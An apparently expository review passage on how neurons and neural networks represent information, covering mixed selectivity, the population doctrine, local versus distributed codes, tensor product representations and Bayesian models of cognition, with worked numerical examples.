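Differences between neurons matter even when there is no noise. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) studied the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for flexible behaviour. Many of its neurons show mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to combinations, such as a particular picture during a particular task. Rigotti and colleagues argued that these neurons make some tasks possible, although they are hard to label and physiologists might be tempted to ignore them.

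A small example shows why. Suppose an animal should press a lever if it sees a light or hears a tone, but not if both occur. Logicians call this rule "exclusive or". One cell is active when the light is on, and another when the tone is on. A downstream neuron computes a weighted sum of their activity, and the animal presses if the sum exceeds a threshold.

No choice of weights will work. The light cell's contribution depends only on the light, and the tone cell's only on the tone, so the sum for "light only" plus the sum for "tone only" must equal the sum for "both" plus the sum for "neither", because each total contains every contribution once. If the two situations that call for a press are both above the threshold, the other two cannot both be below it. Adding a thousand more cells of the same kinds would not help. Adding cells that sum their separate responses to the light and the tone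 would not help either, since the same argument applies.

One cell that is active only when both cues are present solves the problem. With weights of 1 for the light cell, 1 for the tone cell and −2 for the new cell, any threshold between 0 and 1 gives the right answer:

| Situation | Light cell | Tone cell | Conjunctive cell | Weighted sum | Press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
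| Light only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Tone only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

There are 2⁴, or 16, ways to divide the four situations into "press" and "don't press". A weighted sum of the first two cells can produce 14 of them, and adding the third, conjunctive cell makes all 16 possible. If we plot the cells' activity, the first two cells put the four situations at the corners of a square, and the third lifts one corner off the plane, so the activity has three dimensions instead of two.

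Rigotti and colleagues used a similar count to estimate the dimensionality of real recordings from monkeys. They trained linear classifiers, which compute weighted sums like the one above, to separate the task's conditions in many different ways, and counted how many succeeded on trials they had not been trained on. More succeeded when the monkey had responded correctly than when it had made an error, which suggests that the activity had fewer dimensions on error trials.

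Ebitz and Hayden (2021) urge some caution about this result in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*. A classifier can fail because a dimension is missing or because the neurons are noisier. Some errors occur when an animal is exploring other options, which makes activity noisier, and other studies have found that dimensionality can rise during exploration.

*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes an experiment in which mice had to turn towards a reward. The correct direction depended on an exclusive-or combination of two visual cues, one remembered and one seen later. When a mouse turned the wrong way, cells in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, each carried on average 86 per cent less information about this combination. The difference was smaller in the primary visual cortex. Inattention is an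 unlikely explanation, because the cues were identical on correct and incorrect trials and the mice took about as long to complete both. These results are still correlations, and a mouse that misremembered the first cue might show the same loss.

Single-neuron explanations can still work when cells have mixed selectivity. The conjunctive cell in the example is as easy to describe as the other two. A population is harder to describe this way when thousands of cells each respond to a different mixture and no short list of labels covers them.

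*Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports both kinds of cell in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that judged whether two numbers were the same or different, a larger version of the exclusive-or problem. Some neurons responded only to a number, to its place in the sequence or to the decision, and others responded to combinations of these. The population's activity first reflected the numbers in detail, then moved into a few dimensions that reflected the decision, regardless of which numbers the monkey had seen. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, found the useful, non-additive kind of mixing more often in monkeys' prefrontal cortex than in their parietal cortex.

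### The population doctrine

By 2021 some neuroscientists had turned these ideas into a rival to Barlow's neuron doctrine. Ebitz and Hayden define the population doctrine as the belief that the population, rather than the neuron, is the fundamental unit of computation. They trace it to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who argued in 1949 that groups of interconnected cells produce activity that nobody could understand by studying each cell alone. They organise the modern version around five concepts: state spaces, manifolds, coding dimensions, subspaces and dynamics.

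A state space has one axis for each neuron, and the population's activity at any moment is a vector from the origin to a point in this space. In the inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area, the vector's direction reflects which object a monkey is looking at. Jaegle and colleagues found that its length predicted how well the monkey would later remember the object. To measure the length, a researcher has to combine neurons that prefer the object with neurons that prefer something else. Ebitz and Hayden doubt that anyone thinking in terms of single neurons would have combined them.

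Activity usually fills only a small part of the state space, called the manifold. If two groups of neurons inhibit each other, for instance, one is quiet whenever the other is active, and the points fall near a line. To test whether the manifold is a real constraint, Sadtler and colleagues had monkeys control a computer cursor directly with the activity of their neurons. When the experimenters changed the link between neurons and cursor, the monkeys learned the new link more easily if it required patterns on the existing manifold rather than outside it. The limits on learning therefore came partly from how the neurons already varied together.

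A coding dimension is a direction in the state space along which activity varies with a variable the experimenter is studying. Cohen and Maunsell found one for attention in visual area V4. The population's position along this dimension on a single trial predicted how quickly and accurately a monkey would notice a subtle change in a picture. Previous methods could detect an effect of attention only by averaging over many trials.

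Neurons with no tuning of their own can contribute to a coding dimension. Suppose neuron A's activity is a signal plus noise, and neuron B's is the same noise with no signal. A researcher who studied B alone would conclude that it is unrelated to the task, but subtracting B from A recovers the signal perfectly. This is a stronger argument for taking the population as the unit than the population vector is, because no description of what B responds to would show that it is useful.

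Coding dimensions can also change over time. In several memory experiments, the weighted sum of neurons' activity that best revealed the remembered item changed from one moment to the next during the delay. Physiologists once thought that a group of "delay neurons" held items in memory by staying active, in which case the same weighted sum should work throughout the delay. Other studies did find fairly stable codes.

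Several dimensions together form a subspace, and activity in one subspace need not disturb activity in another. Yoo and Hayden recorded neurons while animals considered two rewards, one after the other. The two offers occupied perpendicular subspaces, which suggests that the neurons represented the second offer in comparison with the first. If the neurons had represented only the value of the current offer, both offers should have occupied the same subspace. *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review of population methods, reports that sensory, memory, decision and motor signals can occupy nearly perpendicular dimensions, which reduces interference between them.

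Changes in neurons' activity that cancel out at the muscle may explain how motor cortex can prepare a movement without causing it. Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' activity. If one neuron rises by 5 spikes per second and the other falls by 5, the population's activity has changed but the muscle receives the same drive. Researchers call the set of such changes a null space. If only one of the neurons were recorded, it would appear to be changing the muscle's drive.

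### Reaching as a dynamical system

Dynamics, the last of the five concepts, are the forces that carry the population from one state to the next. The best-known example is a study of reaching by Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), which The Transmitter's *Population coding*, a neuroscience news page, calls foundational. Many motor cortex neurons rise and fall during a reach in ways that don't match its direction or speed. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the population followed a simpler rule:

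dx/dt = Mx

Here x is the population's state in a few dimensions, dx/dt is how fast it is changing, and M is a fixed set of numbers that applies to every reach. In two dimensions, the rule for a steady rotation at speed ω is

dx₁/dt = −ωx₂ and dx₂/dt = ωx₁

When x₁ is large and positive, it pushes x₂ up. As x₂ grows, it pulls x₁ down, and the state moves in a circle. Preparing a reach puts the population at a starting point that depends on the reach, and the same rule then determines how the activity changes for all of them.

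The recorded activity rotated in this way, in the same direction for different reaches, even though reaching isn't a rhythmic movement. A neuron whose activity mixes x₁ and x₂ will show a brief wave whose size and timing depend on the starting point. This explains many responses that look odd when each neuron is compared with the movement. On this view, looking for what each neuron represents is partly a mistake, because its activity is part of the process that generates the movement.

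Rotations alone don't prove the theory. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* showed that simulated neurons tuned to the arm's velocity also produce rotations if they respond with different delays. Shuffling each neuron's responses among the reaches showed that the rotations in real recordings depended on which responses belonged to which reach, as they did in a dynamical model but not in the simulation of tuned neurons. A simulated network with dynamics also developed neurons with preferred directions. The tuning that Georgopoulos and colleagues found is therefore compatible with the dynamical account, and may result from the dynamics.

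Averaging each neuron's responses can also hide differences between brain areas. Hanks and colleagues recorded from rats that were accumulating evidence for a choice. The averaged responses of single neurons looked nearly identical in posterior and frontal cortex, but posterior activity followed the evidence gradually, while frontal activity jumped to one choice or the other.

### Simple tasks, missing mechanisms and wiring

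Critics can reply that population activity looks simple because the experiments are simple. A monkey choosing between left and right needs one dimension to represent the evidence, and perhaps another to record whether the signal to respond has appeared. Researchers who find two or three dimensions in its neural activity might therefore be learning more about the task than about the brain.

Ebitz and Hayden accept that laboratory tasks often have few dimensions but note that behaviour can have more. Mice choosing between two images also took account of irrelevant things, such as the images' locations and their own past choices. Signals related to arousal and to irrelevant movements occur throughout the brain, and some measured manifolds have more dimensions than the task. In a seminar abstract from April 2025, listed on World Wide's *Topic* page for population activity, the Stanford neuroscientist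 Shaul Druckmann reports that large recordings reveal high-dimensional activity even under extremely simplified conditions. This answers the objection but takes away some of the population doctrine's appeal, much of which comes from the hope that a few dimensions will be enough. According to another seminar abstract, on World Wide's *Neural Population* page, the search for fixed, low-dimensional subspaces has overlooked long sequences of activity and codes that drift over time.

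A more basic objection is that a path through state space describes what the neurons do without explaining how they do it. Ebitz and Hayden concede that researchers generally cannot measure dynamics directly, because dynamics depend on the network's wiring, the inputs it receives, and how each neuron responds to its own inputs. Methods that find dimensions shared by two brain areas cannot by themselves show which area influences the other, or whether a third area drives both.

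Population theories can make causal predictions. In one model of decision-making, the population's state rolls like a ball into one of several valleys, each of which corresponds to a choice. If the model is right, disturbing the neurons' activity should have a large effect early in the decision and little effect once the state has settled. Kopec and colleagues disturbed activity in decision-related areas of rodents' brains and found a larger effect early in the decision than late. The model needs only two or three pools of neurons, so this result doesn't show what most individual neurons contribute.

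Standard state-space diagrams also ignore differences between cell types. Each neuron gets an axis, whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. Yet Shadlen and Newsome estimate that only about 15 per cent of the synapses on a cortical neuron are inhibitory, and argue that these have to balance the excitatory ones to keep the neuron from firing at its maximum rate. Two changes of the same size in the state space could therefore have very different effects.

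The details of the wiring matter for mixed selectivity too. Random connections are enough to produce some neurons that respond to combinations. *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) compared a randomly connected network with recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures. Random wiring explained only part of the selectivity in the recordings. Changing the network's connections brought it closer to them, using a rule inspired by Hebb's proposal that neurons strengthen their connections when they are active together.

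Few defenders of the population doctrine want to abandon single neurons. *The geometry of cognition* treats single-neuron recordings as essential for interpreting selectivity, and Ebitz and Hayden hold that a new level of analysis need not replace an old one. They also reject the demand that a population-level finding be impossible to derive from single neurons, and ask instead whether anyone had actually derived it that way.

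## Can a model of the mind use one unit per concept?

Psychologists who simulate the mind on a computer can choose what each unit of a model stands for, whereas physiologists have to discover what a neuron responds to. The simplest choice is a local code (psychologists often say "localist"), which has one unit for each word, face or idea. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart made the classic case against it in *Distributed Representations* (1986). They belonged to the parallel distributed processing (PDP) movement, which models the mind as a network of many simple units that stores knowledge in the strengths of its connections.

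### Generalising from one animal to another

Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. Hinton and colleagues used this example to show that a distributed code generalises without any extra mechanism. Suppose eight units represent three animals:

| Animal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
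| Gorilla | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An output unit for "likes onions" adds up the weights from the active units, and all the weights start at zero. To learn that chimpanzees like onions, the network raises the weight from each of the four active units by 0.25, so the output for "chimpanzee" becomes 1. Gorillas share three of those units, so their output rises to 0.75, although the network was not trained on gorillas. The output for trout rises to only 0.25.

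Suppose the network then learns that gorillas dislike onions, with training alternating between this fact and the one about chimpanzees until both outputs are right. The weights from units 1 to 3 settle at about 0.14, the weight from unit 4 at 0.57 and the weight from unit 5 at −0.43. The output is still 1 for chimpanzees but is now 0 for gorillas and 0.14 for trout. The network now associates liking onions mainly with chimpanzees, which is what a sensible person would conclude from the two facts.

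In a local code, changing the connections of the chimpanzee unit does not affect the gorilla unit. A designer can add links that spread activity from each unit to the units for similar things, but Hinton and colleagues admitted that the result is hard to distinguish from a distributed code, because many units become active in both. The distributed code also depends on suitable patterns. If chimpanzees and trout had similar patterns, the network would wrongly generalise from one to the other as readily as it does between chimpanzees and gorillas.

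### Damage and efficiency

Hinton and colleagues also trained a network to produce the meanings of 20 three-letter words, where each meaning was a random set of semantic features. The network had 20 units between the letters and the meanings, and each unit helped represent many words. The trained network was right 99.9 per cent of the time. With one of the 20 units removed, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, spread over several words. If each unit had stood for one word, removing a unit would have made the network fail every test of that word, or about 500 tests in 10,000 if every word came up equally often. Spare copies of each unit would prevent this, but the local code would then need more units.

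In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced the exact meaning of another word. Hinton and colleagues compared this with deep dyslexia, in which a person with brain damage may read "peach" as "apricot". They also damaged the network by adding noise to its connections, then retrained it on only some of the words. Its performance on the omitted words also improved, even though the words and meanings had been paired at random. The retraining removed noise from connections that all the words shared, which couldn't happen if each word had its own unit and connections.

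This network had as many middle units as words, so it needed no fewer units than a local code would. The argument that distributed codes are more efficient rests on calculations. For example, a dot can appear anywhere on a square. If 100 units divide the square into a 10 × 10 grid, they can distinguish 10 positions along a line across it. If they instead respond to overlapping circles, each with a radius one fifth of the square's width, the line passes through about 40 circles and crosses about 80 edges, and the set of active units changes at each edge. Each unit locates the dot less precisely, but together the units are about eight times as precise as the grid. In a space of k dimensions, the precision of n such units is proportional to n × r^(k−1), where r is the radius, so doubling the radius in six dimensions makes the code 32 times as precise. But this works only when dots are far apart,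 because with many dots in each circle the pattern of active units no longer shows where any of them is.

The same economy is possible for words and meanings, even when the pairings are arbitrary. Suppose each middle unit responds to w words and supports every semantic feature that any of those words has. Each word activates u units, and a feature becomes active only if all u support it. If a proportion p of words have a given feature, the chance that it wrongly becomes active is

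[1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

With 40 words per unit and 10 units per word, 1,000 units are enough for 4,000 words. If one word in a hundred has a given semantic feature, the chance of an error is about 1 in 78,000, but it rises to about 85 per cent if one word in ten has the feature. Using fewer units than words therefore depends on semantic features being rare.

### A reading model with a unit for every word

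Localist models can still explain a good deal of behaviour. The standard example is the interactive activation model. McClelland and Rumelhart built it to explain why people perceive letters better in words than in isolation (*An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, 1981). The model has units for the strokes in letters, for each letter in each position and for whole words. The original had 14 stroke units for each letter position and 1,179 four-letter words, according to *Context Effects in Letter Perception*, which describes a simplified version.

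Suppose a reader sees TIME with a smudged last letter that could be E or F. The visible strokes activate both letter units equally. The units for T, I and M in the first three positions activate the unit for TIME and inhibit the units for words that don't fit. The TIME unit then sends activity back to its four letters, so E becomes more active than F. The letters in a non-word such as TIPE also receive some feedback, because they partly activate the units for several words that share them.

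Every unit in this model has a known meaning because McClelland and Rumelhart assigned it and chose the unit's connections to match. An active TIME unit, for example, means there is evidence that the word is TIME. Hinton and colleagues warned that this kind of understanding can be illusory when the behaviour comes from the whole pattern of interactions. They also saw distributed codes as a way to build more abstract models from neuron-like parts. On that view, the TIME unit may stand for a pattern over many neurons, so a psychologist can use it without predicting that an electrode would find a TIME neuron.

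### The dispute over grandmother cells

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers made the bolder claim that the brain has cells like these word units. He cited recordings of highly selective neurons, including cells that respond to one person, and argued that these findings fit localist models better than PDP models. In 2010 Plaut and McClelland replied in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* that a cell's selective activity doesn't show that it represents a thing by itself.

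Part of the disagreement is about what "codes for" means. Bowers held that a neuron may respond to several things and still code for only one. Localists need this distinction because, in the reading model, the input BLUR partly activates the unit for BLUE, even though that unit stands only for BLUE. Plaut and McClelland objected that Bowers never defined "codes for", and suggested that the phrase must refer to where knowledge is stored. In the reading model, the knowledge that TIME is a word is stored only in the connections of the TIME unit, so deleting that unit would remove it. Recording the unit's activity could not show this, because a unit can also respond selectively when the knowledge is spread over many connections.

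The model's letter units also cause confusion. Each word activates several of them, and each unit takes part in many words. Plaut and McClelland therefore call this level localist for letters and distributed for words. *A theory of the brain*, which defends local codes, agrees about the facts but calls the letter units localist without qualification, since each has a meaning by itself. No experiment could settle this disagreement, because both descriptions are true of the same model.

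Recordings give some evidence of how selective real neurons are. In one study that Plaut and McClelland discuss, one neuron out of 850 in a monkey's temporal lobe responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. As with concept cells, a different set of pictures might have given a different count. In a 2008 analysis of human recordings, Quian Quiroga and colleagues estimated that a familiar thing activates about two in every thousand neurons in the medial temporal lobe, or about two million cells, and that each cell may respond to 50 to 150 things.

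Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 things a neuron responds to might all be views of one person. Plaut and McClelland replied that the estimate implies a neuron responds to at least 0.2 per cent of all distinct things. If that share were just one thing, there could be only 500 things in total, which is far too few. This is a good argument against one neuron for one thing in that region, but it doesn't show whether the things a neuron responds to have something in common.

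The hardest question Plaut and McClelland raise for a model with one unit per concept is what counts as a single concept. Someone who eats toast every morning never sees the same piece twice, so recognising today's piece has to depend on experience with other pieces. A single unit for all toast would ignore differences in the bread, the toasting and the topping, some of which will sometimes matter. More specialised units would have the same problem with finer differences. If every remembered piece has its own unit, recognising a new piece depends on many units together, so the code is no longer local.

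Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, replies to critics that the theory has always been about familiar items, and that nobody proposed neurons for novel faces or unfamiliar words. This makes the theory easier to defend, but it doesn't explain the toast example. Localist models suit words particularly well because a language supplies a list of them, but there is no such list for most of what people recognise.

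Bowers also disagreed with Plaut and McClelland about what PDP theory predicts. Bowers took the theory to require codes in which many units are active and each responds to unrelated things, so a PDP network that learned selective units would count against the theory. Plaut and McClelland answered that the theory requires no particular code, because a network learns whatever code suits its task. Many units tend to be active when similar inputs need similar outputs, and fewer when the pairings are arbitrary, as with faces and names.

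### The superposition catastrophe

Holding several things in mind at once is difficult for a distributed code. Suppose a network represents words by their letters. With the number after each letter giving its position, four words have these patterns:

| Word | L1 | I2 | O2 | N3 | V3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| LOVE | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LIVE | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
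| LONE | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the network holds LINE and LOVE together by adding their patterns, the result is (2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2). LIVE and LONE give the same result, so the network's activity does not show which pair it is holding. This is the superposition catastrophe, a name that Bowers and colleagues trace to Christoph von der Malsburg in 1986. Superposition in AI models is a different idea, which concerns how many features fit into a limited number of neurons. With one unit for each word, the two pairs activate different units and can be told apart.

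Copying the network would also avoid the problem, since each copy could hold one word. McClelland's *A Scheme for Programming Parallel Processing Structures on the Fly* notes that processing several patterns at once had previously required such copies, and proposes loading the connections from a central store when needed.

### Networks that hold several words

Bowers and colleagues proposed that the need to hold several things at once might explain why some cortical neurons are so selective. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), they trained a PDP network to hold several words at once over the same units. Some units learned to respond to single letters or single words, and more did so when the network had to hold more words together. The University of Bristol's *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014) reports that when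 a network held only one word at a time, each of its units responded to many words.

The follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015), tested whether such a network could also handle new words. It used a network with 200 hidden units and an artificial language of 1,000 three-letter words. The network received lists of up to nine words and had to repeat them in order. One version learned lists drawn from 30 of the words, and another learned lists drawn from 300. For comparison, networks of the same design learned the same vocabularies one word at a time.

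The researchers looked for selective units by measuring the smallest gap in a unit's activation between any word containing a letter and any word without it. A perfect letter detector scores 1.

| Training | Result with unfamiliar words | Selective units (score above 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words, vocabulary of 30 | 81% correct | None |
| Single words, vocabulary of 300 | 100% correct | None |
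| Lists, vocabulary of 30 | Almost total failure | None |
| Lists, vocabulary of 300 | Nearly as good as with familiar words | 33, covering 23 of 30 letters |

Bowers and colleagues think the network trained on 30 words resolved ambiguous sums by favoring familiar words. If a network has been trained on LINE and LOVE but not on LIVE or LONE, it can safely output the first pair when a sum fits both. The same strategy makes it fail on new words. With 300 training words, too many combinations would fit each sum for this strategy to work, so the network learned letter detectors instead.

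The harder task also needed more training, which might have produced the selective units by itself. To test this, the researchers made the single-word task harder by removing hidden units. With only ten left, the network needed 10 million trials to learn, but none of its units passed the stricter selectivity threshold of 0.5. This supports the explanation that the selective units arose because the network had to hold several words at once.

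Letter-selective units were still a minority of the 200 hidden units, and a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. Two units responded to the letter I, with selectivity scores of 0.99 and 0.42. Removing the 0.99 unit did no harm, but removing the 0.42 unit made the network fail on every word containing I. On average, removing a unit that became active for a letter caused failure on 25 per cent of the words with that letter and almost none of the others. The only X detector, with a score of 0.86, was unnecessary, so the network probably also represented X in a distributed way.

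Letter detectors also leave part of the problem unsolved, because if they only signal which letters are present, they can't distinguish the pair LINE and LOVE from the pair LIVE and LONE. The network repeated whole lists in order, so either the strength of the detectors' activity or the many less selective units must have carried information about which letters belonged together. Bowers and colleagues accept that distributed codes can support memory for lists in other designs, for example by activating one word at a time in rapid alternation. They also don't rule out a distributed solution that keeps several words active at once.

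### Binding fillers to roles

Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations are such a solution. They treat a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, in roles, such as "first" and "second". Each filler and each role has its own vector. To bind them, the network multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector, and it then adds up the results for all the pairs:

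h = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

Here h is the activity of all the units, fᵢ is a filler, rᵢ is its role, and ⊗ means multiplying every entry of the filler by every entry of the role.

Take the same letter patterns, with the vector (1, 1) for "first" and (1, −1) for "second". The network now needs 12 units, in two rows of six:

| Words held | Row | L1 | I2 | O2 | N3 | V3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE, then LOVE | A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
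| | B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| LIVE, then LONE | A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | B | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Row A is the ambiguous sum, but row B distinguishes the pairs. Adding the rows and halving the result recovers the first word, and subtracting B from A and halving the result recovers the second. The general method, called unbinding, always works if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. The drawback is that the number of units is the length of a filler vector times the length of a role vector.

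The choice of role vectors determines whether the individual units are readable. With (1, 0) for "first" and (0, 1) for "second", each word would have its own row, and one unit would mean "the first word has N in third position". Both versions hold the same information, and the same method recovers the words from either.

Hinton and colleagues had already suggested combining each part of a structure with its role, and researchers are now looking for this arrangement in language models. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) began with small networks trained to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. They approximated each network's activation vector by applying a learned linear transformation to a tensor product. When they replaced the real vector with the approximation, the network still gave the right answer 99.97 per cent of the time.

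Zhang and McCoy then gave three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B) sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." and approximated the activation vector at the full stop, using the words as fillers and subject, verb and object as roles. The approximation accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in every model. It also worked on some combinations of word and role that they had left out when fitting it, which suggests that a word contributes something similar in different roles. A list of unrelated features, with one for "actor as subject" and another for "actor as object", would not predict this.

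Zhang and McCoy tested for an effect on behaviour using prompts that a model should complete with the subject of an earlier sentence. In a standard intervention called activation patching, researchers copy an activation vector from a run with one subject into a run with another and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the change to the vector from their fillers and roles. The calculated change had almost exactly the same effects across layers and positions as real patching, with correlations above 0.999 in all three models.

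Zhang and McCoy chose the roles themselves, and the sentences used to fit the approximation all had the same form, so a word's grammatical role always matched its position. The results may not extend to ordinary text, where sentence structure varies. They also don't show whether the models' individual neurons are readable, because the learned transformation can mix the entries of the tensor product in any proportions before they are compared with the activation vector.

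## Can probabilities explain behaviour without any account of neurons?

Bowers and McClelland disagree about whether the brain has neurons that stand for single words or faces, but both have criticised probabilistic models of cognition, which explain thought without mentioning neurons. Researchers who use these models work out what problem a person faces, use probability theory to calculate the best solution, and compare it with what people do.

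### Marr's three levels

The approach owes much to David Marr, who had objected that Barlow's neuron doctrine left out the problem the system solves. Marr distinguished three levels of explanation, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate with a supermarket cash register:

- The computational level covers what the system does and why. The cash register adds.
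- The algorithmic level covers how the system represents information and what steps it follows. The machine might use decimal digits, starting from the right and carrying, or it might use binary.
- The implementation level covers the physical parts, such as gears or silicon chips.

Anyone who knows that the machine adds can predict that it will show 101 for items costing 89 and 12, without knowing how it works inside. But that knowledge doesn't help them predict what it will show after a gear loses a tooth.

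The question of whether one neuron or many represent something belongs to the lower two levels. He and colleagues apply these levels to deception by AI systems. At the computational level, a researcher would ask what counts as lying for such a system and what determines whether it lies. At the implementation level, they would ask whether particular parts of the network represent the truth or the whole network does. Someone could know exactly when a system lies without knowing where to look for that representation.

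### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (2000), Tenenbaum tested a probabilistic model with a game. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees one or more randomly chosen accepted numbers and judges which others the program would accept.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis about the program once the player has seen the examples:

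posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The prior is the probability of the hypothesis before any examples, and the likelihood is the probability of these examples if the hypothesis is true. ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each hypothesis's product of prior and likelihood by the sum of these products gives its posterior.

If a rule covers |h| numbers, each has a 1/|h| chance of coming up as an example. The likelihood of n independent examples that fit the rule is therefore (1/|h|)ⁿ. "Powers of two" covers six numbers (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), and "even numbers" covers fifty.

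| Examples | Likelihood, powers of two | Likelihood, even numbers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/6 | 1/50 | 8 to 1 |
| 16, 8 | 1/36 | 1/2,500 | 69 to 1 |
| 16, 8, 2 | 1/216 | 1/125,000 | 579 to 1 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 1/1,296 | 1/6,250,000 | about 4,800 to 1 |

All four examples fit both rules, but four numbers drawn at random from the even numbers would be very unlikely to all be powers of two. Tenenbaum's model gives the two rules the same prior, so the posterior also favours powers of two by about 4,800 to 1. Even a player who initially thought "even numbers" a hundred times more likely would still favour powers of two by 48 to 1 after seeing the examples.

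The model calculates the probability that the program accepts a new number by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it. If these two rules were the only hypotheses, the probability for 10 would be about 11 per cent after the first example and 0.02 per cent after all four.

Eight people played the game, rating 30 test numbers each time. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 slightly above 9 and 17 above 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated every number close to 0 or 1, depending on whether it was a power of two. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, ratings fell gradually outside the range of the examples, dropping below 0.5 for numbers more than two or three beyond it. In the model, "16 to 23" covers eight numbers and "15 to 24" covers ten, so the four examples are only (10/8)⁴, or 2.4, times as probable under the shorter range.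 Many ranges therefore remain plausible, and averaging over them produces the same gradual decline.

The full model had 5,083 hypotheses, nearly all of them ranges, and accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the ratings. A version that left out the sizes of the hypotheses accounted for 74 per cent, and one that used only the smallest hypothesis that fitted accounted for 47 per cent.

But size alone doesn't explain people's choices. The rule "powers of two except 4 and 32" covers exactly the four examples, so its likelihood is about five times that of "powers of two". Tenenbaum's model doesn't include this rule because he chose only hypotheses that seemed psychologically plausible, guided partly by an analysis of people's judgments of how similar the digits 0 to 9 are. The calculation therefore explains how people choose among the rules they think of, but not why they think of those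 rules.

Tenenbaum's theory neither requires nor excludes a "powers of two" neuron. He presents it as a computational-level account and suggests only that separate neural circuits might handle rules and similarity.

### Function first or mechanism first?

Two opposing articles in 2010 argued for and against this approach. In *Probabilistic models of cognition*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010) argued for starting with function. People constantly draw conclusions that go beyond their evidence, so something other than the data must lead them to favour one conclusion over another. Griffiths and colleagues call these influences inductive biases. A Bayesian model represents them explicitly as priors, so researchers can change them and see which version matches people's judgements.

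In one study, people learned that animals such as horses, cows and dolphins shared a property, and judged whether all mammals had it. A model that arranged the animals in a tree matched their judgements better than one that placed them in a two-dimensional space. The spatial model did better on a similar question about artefacts found near American cities. Griffiths and colleagues object that connectionist modellers, who build networks of neuron-like units, usually commit to distributed codes before asking which kind of representation a task needs.

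They do not claim that neurons hold explicit probabilities or that people apply Bayes' rule in their heads. One of their examples is an ordinary layered network. Training it to reduce errors can amount to searching for the most probable set of weights, although no unit calculates a probability and each responds only to activity and error signals from its neighbours.

In *Letting structure emerge*, McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010) argued that the structure in thought and language arises from many simple processes, much as ants build elaborate nests without a plan. On this view, trees and grammars only approximate this structure. Predatory birds, fish and mammals, for instance, share properties that don't follow the branches of any tree of species. A network that adjusts its connections gradually can learn both these similarities and the ones that do follow the branches.

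McClelland and colleagues' most detailed example is an error that babies make at eight to ten months. A baby who has repeatedly found a toy under the right-hand lid will often reach there again after watching someone hide it under the left-hand one. The traditional explanation is that the baby doesn't yet understand that objects exist independently of its own actions. The researchers prefer a model in which a population of neuron-like units represents the direction of the reach, and the memory of earlier reaches competes with the sight of the new hiding place. The model correctly predicted that babies would sometimes make the error when there was no toy at all, and that changing their posture would remove it. Babies' beliefs about objects don't easily explain either result.

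Most of this evidence does not bear on the choice between single neurons and populations. A brain could store a tree of species with one neuron per species or with overlapping patterns. The experiments with babies support a particular theory of reaching, but they measured where babies reached, and the "neurons" were units in a simulation.

One of McClelland and colleagues' arguments does depend on the neural code. A distributed network tends to lose old facts when it has to learn new, conflicting ones quickly. A very sparse code allows fast learning but makes general patterns harder to learn. In 1995 McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly therefore proposed that the brain has two memory systems, a hippocampus that learns quickly and a neocortex that learns slowly. Other possible mechanisms would not have this trade-off, so nobody could have predicted the division from the purpose of memory alone.

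McClelland and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people learned which events predicted which. With plenty of time, they could reason correctly about causes. When they had to respond quickly, they seemed to learn by something more like gradually adjusting connections. The statistics were the same in both cases, so a computational-level analysis would have treated them alike. Griffiths and colleagues see no contradiction, since different mechanisms can approximate the same solution. But predicting what a hurried person will do still requires knowing which mechanism is at work.

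### Can Bayesian models fit anything?

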